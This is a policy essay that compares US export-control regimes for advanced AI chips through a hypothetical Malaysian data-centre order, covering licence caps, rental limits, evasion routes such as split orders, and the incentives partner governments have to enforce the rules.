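Suppose a Malaysian-owned company wants to install 10,000 GB300-class chips in a new data centre in Johor. It plans to rent 2,000 of them to a company with a Chinese parent and the rest to customers with no link to China. The order is realistic, at a little over half the size of the GB300 order that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary placed in July 2025.

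At about 60,000 TPP per chip, the order comes to 600 million TPP, or roughly 38,000 H100-equivalents. The Chinese-owned tenant would use 120 million TPP. At Megaspeed's price, the chips would cost about $520 million. For now, everyone in the example is honest and nobody plans to move the chips.

### The order as placed

Under the 2023 rules, the operator only had to satisfy the seller, because Malaysia was in none of the listed country groups and the operator has no Chinese parent. The tenant would have needed a licence to buy the 2,000 chips itself, but not to rent them, because BIS did not treat renting as an export.

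Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the seller would have needed a licence, and this order would have used 76% of Malaysia's three-year cap. BIS would have applied a presumption of approval if the company had applied early. If other Malaysian buyers had already received licences for more than 190 million TPP, or about 3,200 GB300s, the order would have pushed the total over the cap.

The operator would have done better to become a national validated end user. Even the lowest cap for such companies, 633 million TPP in early 2025, had room for 10,000 chips. It could also have kept its Chinese tenant, as long as the tenant did not train a model with more than 10^26 operations. A GB300 performs about 2.5 petaflops in a 16-bit format, so at 40% of peak speed:

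2,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^18 operations per second

At that rate, the tenant would need about 19 months to reach the limit, so the condition would hardly have affected it.

Malaysia has no Gulf-style deal. If Washington had given it the terms the UAE received in July 2026, the operator could have bought any number of chips without a licence, provided it was on the approved list. If it wasn't, it could have asked to join, and the Commerce Secretary would have had 30 days to decide and BIS another five to tell the company, according to the Federal Register.

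Between July and November 2026, an approved operator could also have rented the 2,000 chips to an ordinary Chinese company without a licence. The November limit on renting seems to have ended this. Morrison Foerster note that the limit is in section 744.24 of the export regulations, and BIS wrote in the July rule that approval does not override the licence requirements in part 744, which concern a chip's use and user. Even G42 should therefore now need a licence to supply a Chinese-owned tenant with 2,000 GB300s.

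The draft that the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026 would have required assurances from Malaysia's government, because the order was for more than about 1,000 chips. The company's timetable would have depended on officials in Kuala Lumpur as well as Washington. Press accounts of the draft do not mention any terms on renting.

Under the November 2026 rule, the order needs a licence for two separate reasons. Malaysia is a listed country, and the tenant would receive ten times the 12 million TPP that a data centre may supply to Chinese-owned companies without a licence. Even if the operator cut the tenant's share to 200 chips, or the tenant used its chips only to recommend videos, the order would still need a licence because of the country.

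| Rules | Licence for the order? | Who decides | What BIS learns about use | Main routes left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 rules | No | The seller | Nothing | Smuggling, shell buyers, remote access |
| AI Diffusion Rule, ordinary licence | Yes, with a presumption of approval below the cap | BIS | Whatever it asks for in the licence | Smuggling up to the cap, remote access |
| AI Diffusion Rule, validated end user | No, once approved | BIS and other departments | Chip stock, uses and customers, twice a year | Remote access, except for the largest training runs |
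| Gulf-style deal, July 2026 terms | No, if the operator is on the list | The Commerce Secretary | Not public | Remote access, until the November rule |
| Withdrawn 2026 draft | Yes | US officials, after assurances from Malaysia | Not public | Remote access, as far as press reports show |
| November 2026 rule | Yes, because of both the country and the tenant | BIS | The details in the application, plus any reports the licence requires | Smuggling after delivery, tenants with hidden owners |

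For this honest operator, the November rule is the strictest of the five on renting and the AI Diffusion Rule is the strictest on quantity. The ranking changes once a buyer rearranges its business to suit the rules.

### An American operator

If the company in Johor had an American parent, the November rule would no longer require a licence because of the country, but the shipments would have to be reported each month. The order would still need a licence because of the tenant. If the tenant also took only 200 chips, the whole order could go ahead without a licence.

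The AI Diffusion Rule was much stricter for a new American company. Under the 7% limit, a universal validated end user had to own at least 8.6 billion TPP in total, or about 143,000 GB300s, to put 600 million TPP in one middle-group country. Only a very large company could have done this. A smuggler's newly formed front company in Delaware would have needed an ordinary licence.

The November exemption has no such test of size, so a change in the operator's nationality is enough to avoid the country listing. How much this matters depends on how closely BIS reads the monthly reports. Exempting Microsoft probably does little harm to security. But if the operator were an American company with no track record and no other data centres, BIS would give up its chance to ask questions before the chips left.

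### A site in an unlisted country

If the Malaysian company built in the Philippines instead, the November rule's country requirement would no longer apply, because it depends on where the chips go. The rule's limit on renting would still apply, because it covers data centres everywhere. The operator could avoid needing a licence only by giving up most of its business with the Chinese-owned tenant.

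A deal with one country is easy to avoid if a nearby country is unrestricted. A Gulf-style deal with Malaysia would not apply in the Philippines, where the company could have bought the chips before November without a licence or any security terms. The UAE deal was harder to avoid because buyers in the UAE and most neighbouring countries had needed licences since 2023.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have treated the Philippine order like the Malaysian one. But the Philippines had its own cap, so a company could have used the Philippine allowance if Malaysia's had run out. The withdrawn draft would have required assurances from the Philippine government instead of the Malaysian government.

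### An order split among small buyers

This change would have weakened the AI Diffusion Rule the most. Its exception for small orders allowed each ultimate parent 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 448 GB300s. Twenty-three companies with apparently separate owners could have bought all 10,000 chips without a licence, and none would have counted against Malaysia's cap.

Under the withdrawn draft, splitting the purchase among about ten buyers would have been enough to avoid government assurances. The buyers would still have faced a simplified review or, if exempt, monitoring and software to prevent them from linking their chips into a large cluster. A smuggler who only wanted to resell the chips in China would have worried more about the monitoring than the software.

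Splitting the purchase does not help in Malaysia under the November rule, since each buyer needs a licence. It would not help under a Gulf-style deal either, because buyers not on the list also need a licence. But an operator can split the rented chips. If it put 200 in each of ten unlinked data centres, none of the centres would exceed the threshold.

| Rules | American parent | Site in the Philippines | Many small buyers |
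|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 rules | Still no licence | Still no licence | Still no licence |
| AI Diffusion Rule | No licence, but only for a very large approved company | Licence, with a fresh country cap | No licence, with 23 apparent owners |
| Gulf-style deal | No licence for companies on the list | The deal does not apply | Unlisted buyers need licences |
| Withdrawn 2026 draft | No exemption reported | Assurances from the Philippine government | No assurances needed, with about ten buyers |
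| November 2026 rule | Licence only because of the tenant | Licence only because of the tenant | Licences still needed in Malaysia |

Combining two changes gets around the November rule altogether. The Malaysian company could build ten unlinked sites in the Philippines, with 1,000 chips at each, and rent 200 per site to the Chinese-owned tenant. The company would get all 10,000 chips and the tenant all 2,000, without a licence. Splitting the tenant's chips this way would make them much less useful for training. Building ten small sites also costs more than building one large one, and BIS could add the Philippines to its list before they were finished.

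### Displacement and the cost of licensing everyone

The argument for worldwide licences is strongest when buyers can easily move an order to another country. *The US AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), from the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, compares three possible successors to the cancelled rule: no new worldwide rule, revised tiers, and a strict worldwide default with exemptions granted through bilateral deals. Without a worldwide rule, companies would have less paperwork, but smugglers could keep using intermediaries in unrestricted countries.

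Buyers seem to find gaps in export controls quickly. According to the South China Morning Post's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments*, a chip industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips were shipped while enforcement was in doubt, in the year before BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences. That would be more than the central estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024. However, the figure comes from one unnamed person, and it is not known how many of the chips went to buyers who should have had a licence.

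Companies can also rent chips instead of buying them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls renting through the cloud "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies. A worldwide licence for buyers that didn't limit what they do with the chips would therefore still let restricted companies get around the controls by renting.

Requiring licences for everyone, however, creates more administrative work. The United States Studies Centre argues that export controls become harder to enforce as they reach further beyond US territory. BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in 2023, and its staff had grown only slightly. If officials spend their time on applications from Germany and Portugal, they have less time to look into suspicious resellers in Southeast Asia.

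Waiting costs a company far more than filling in the application form. BIS estimates that the form takes about half an hour, and that the UAE's new status would save companies about 50 applications and $950 a year across all the goods concerned. If the Johor company had borrowed its $520 million at 8%, a 38-day delay would cost it more than $4 million in interest, and a six-month delay about $21 million.

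An exemption for small orders reduces the number of applications but makes it easier to split a large order among shell companies. With a limit of 448 chips per buyer, a smuggler who wants 10,000 needs 23 shell companies. With a limit of 50, the smuggler needs 200, which would be much harder to keep secret, but many more universities and small companies would have to apply. Neither the smuggling cases nor the AI Diffusion Rule, which never took effect, shows what the best limit is.

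The November rule avoids much of this trade-off for renting. It targets data centres with large Chinese-owned customers, so a Polish operator with European customers has nothing to file. BIS cannot target smugglers in the same way, because they do not declare where the chips will end up. To catch them before delivery, BIS has to examine orders that look innocent.

### Published terms and bargaining power

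A bank considering a loan to the Johor company could have used the AI Diffusion Rule to work out how many chips the company might receive by 2027. It would still have had to guess how quickly BIS would act and how much of Malaysia's cap was left. Under a deal like the UAE's, the bank would also have to guess whether the two governments would agree, and on what.

The United States Studies Centre sees benefits and drawbacks in a strict default with negotiated exemptions. Washington could ask for security measures, investment or joint research in exchange for chips. But the exemptions could lead to favouritism, and companies would find the rules harder to predict. Even a close ally such as Australia, which had guaranteed good access under the tiers, would have to keep showing that its policies matched American priorities.

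Australia also had a selfish reason to like the tiers, because they would have held back its competitors for data centre investment. A country in the middle group could therefore find the same rule predictable, because its terms were published in advance, and still object to it as unfair.

A known threshold also helps dishonest buyers, who can order 440 chips if they know that BIS will not require a licence for fewer than 448. Officials who negotiate each deal can change their questions when they learn of a new trick, and need not reveal what would make them suspicious.

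RAND and the Carnegie Endowment have proposed a middle course, according to the United States Studies Centre. BIS would keep the tiers, admit more countries to the top one, and publish the criteria for moving up. A country would have to comply with the rules, adopt technical safeguards and align itself with US strategic interests. Malaysia would then know more about how to get better access. Washington would lose some bargaining power because outsiders can check whether a country meets the first two criteria. The third is vague enough to preserve much of that power, and a country that was good at preventing diversion could still fail it because of an unrelated dispute.

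Bargaining has already changed the controls. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's AI chips "anywhere in the world" would violate US export rules. China accused Washington of undermining trade talks, and the Commerce Department removed the phrase. The next month, the United States lifted restrictions on chip-design software as part of an agreement that covered Chinese exports of rare earths. Officials who treat a control as something to trade may give it up for a benefit unrelated to chips.

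The November rule could go the same way. According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), BIS issued it as President Trump left for a trip that included a meeting with Xi Jinping, and Trump often threatens China over technology before such meetings. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was also under pressure over smuggling, which is enough to explain the timing. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the two presidents were due to meet, so Trump did not trade it away beforehand.

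### A cap on losses or trust in a partner

The case for a cap does not depend on anyone being honest. The case for a deal depends on how much the partner lets through:

chips lost = chips delivered × share diverted

Qatar may receive 300,000 chips through 2028. If they are all GB300s, they total 18 billion TPP, about 23 times what the AI Diffusion Rule allowed a country under its cap. A deal of this size therefore has to keep diversion below 4.4% to lose less computing power than a capped country would if its entire allocation were diverted.

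This comparison is unfair to the deal in one respect. A few large data centres with American operators may well lose less than 1% of their chips, while small traders in a capped country could divert nearly everything they receive. At a 1% loss rate, Qatar would lose 3,000 chips. A capped country that received its full 13,200 GB300s and lost half would lose 6,600.

The cap also did not count chips for validated end users and small buyers, and it did not restrict renting. The Johor company could have rented all 10,000 chips to Chinese customers for inference without using any more of Malaysia's allowance.

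So the choice between a deal and a cap depends on what BIS can observe. Where inspectors can count the chips and test that they work, a large deal can be safer than its size suggests. If the conditions are secret and no independent party checks them, outsiders have no basis for estimating what share of the chips is diverted. A cap is then the more cautious choice, even though it also restricts honest buyers.

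The November threshold acts as a cap on rented computing for each data centre or group of linked data centres. BIS accepts that 200 GB300s, which fall below the threshold, may serve a Chinese company whose intentions it does not know. Above the threshold, officials have to decide whether they trust the operator's account of the customer.

### What a partner gains by enforcing

Under the 2023 rules, Malaysia had little direct reason to stop smuggling. Chips that went on to China did not reduce what Malaysian companies could buy, and local freight companies and traders earned money from handling them. A government might still act to protect its reputation or its relations with Washington.

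Under the AI Diffusion Rule, however, if traders had obtained licences for 200 million TPP and sent the chips to China, the Johor company could no longer have fitted its order under the cap. Honest data centre owners would therefore have had a good reason to press their government to stop the traders. BIS never enforced the caps, so nobody knows whether the owners would have done so.

In the Gulf, the companies receiving the chips are close to the state. The government could lose its own supply after a serious diversion, so it has a strong reason to prevent one, but also a reason to keep quiet about one that has already happened. This makes independent inspections more important in such a deal.

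The United States can also reward enforcement. In October 2025, the Republican senator Tom Cotton (2025) wrote to Lutnick that Malaysian officials had begun cracking down on diversion and deserved American help. He suggested sharing information with Malaysia and helping it screen foreign investors and identify the real owners of its new data centre companies. Malaysia could also test software that makes chips harder to divert, and shipments with such protections could clear customs faster.

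Better ownership records would also help honest operators. The Johor company has to know whether a tenant has a Chinese parent, and a Malaysian registry of real owners could settle some cases that a private search could not. Faster customs clearance would give buyers a reason to accept the protections without a new law requiring them to.

The November rule relies more on threats, such as import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes in its summary how the Commerce Secretary can add a country to the list but gives no test for removing one. BIS listed Malaysia about a year after Cotton praised its efforts. Malaysian officials could conclude that enforcement does not earn better treatment, though American officials could answer that Malaysia had not done enough.

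In explaining the UAE's improved status, BIS credited the country with effective export controls, but also cited its military cooperation against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Malaysia cannot match all three, and it is unclear how much the controls counted on their own. If Washington wants other governments to inspect more cargo and question more data centre owners, it would help to tell them how much access those steps can earn.

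### After a change of administration

The AI Diffusion Rule lasted four months before the Trump administration stopped it, but Trump continued and greatly expanded the Biden administration's cooperation with the UAE. This suggests that arrangements with a partner are harder to abandon, because the other government and the companies investing there would object. However, this compares only one rule with one partnership, and Trump had his own reasons for wanting the Gulf deals.

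Policy can also change within one administration. On 15 April 2025, the Trump administration extended its restrictions to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China. About three months later, it told Nvidia that it would approve licences for the chip. A company planning a data centre over five years has to allow for such reversals as well as elections.

BIS can change its rules quickly because export control law exempts it from the usual requirements to invite public comment and delay a rule's start. The UAE's new status, for example, took effect on the day BIS released the rule. A future administration could use the same power to remove the five-country list or the limit on renting. It could tighten an unpublished framework even more quietly, if the other government agreed.

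A law would last longer. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, and Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that it would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet or through cloud services. That would make the limit on renting harder to challenge in court. But the bill would not require BIS to regulate this use, so a president who disliked the limit could still drop it. If the Senate does not pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the House will have to start again.

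A mistaken early approval is harder to correct than a mistaken early refusal. Once the Johor company has received its 10,000 GB300s under loose rules, a stricter administration cannot recall them. If BIS instead refuses the order, a more permissive administration can approve it a year later, though by then the company may have lost its customers.
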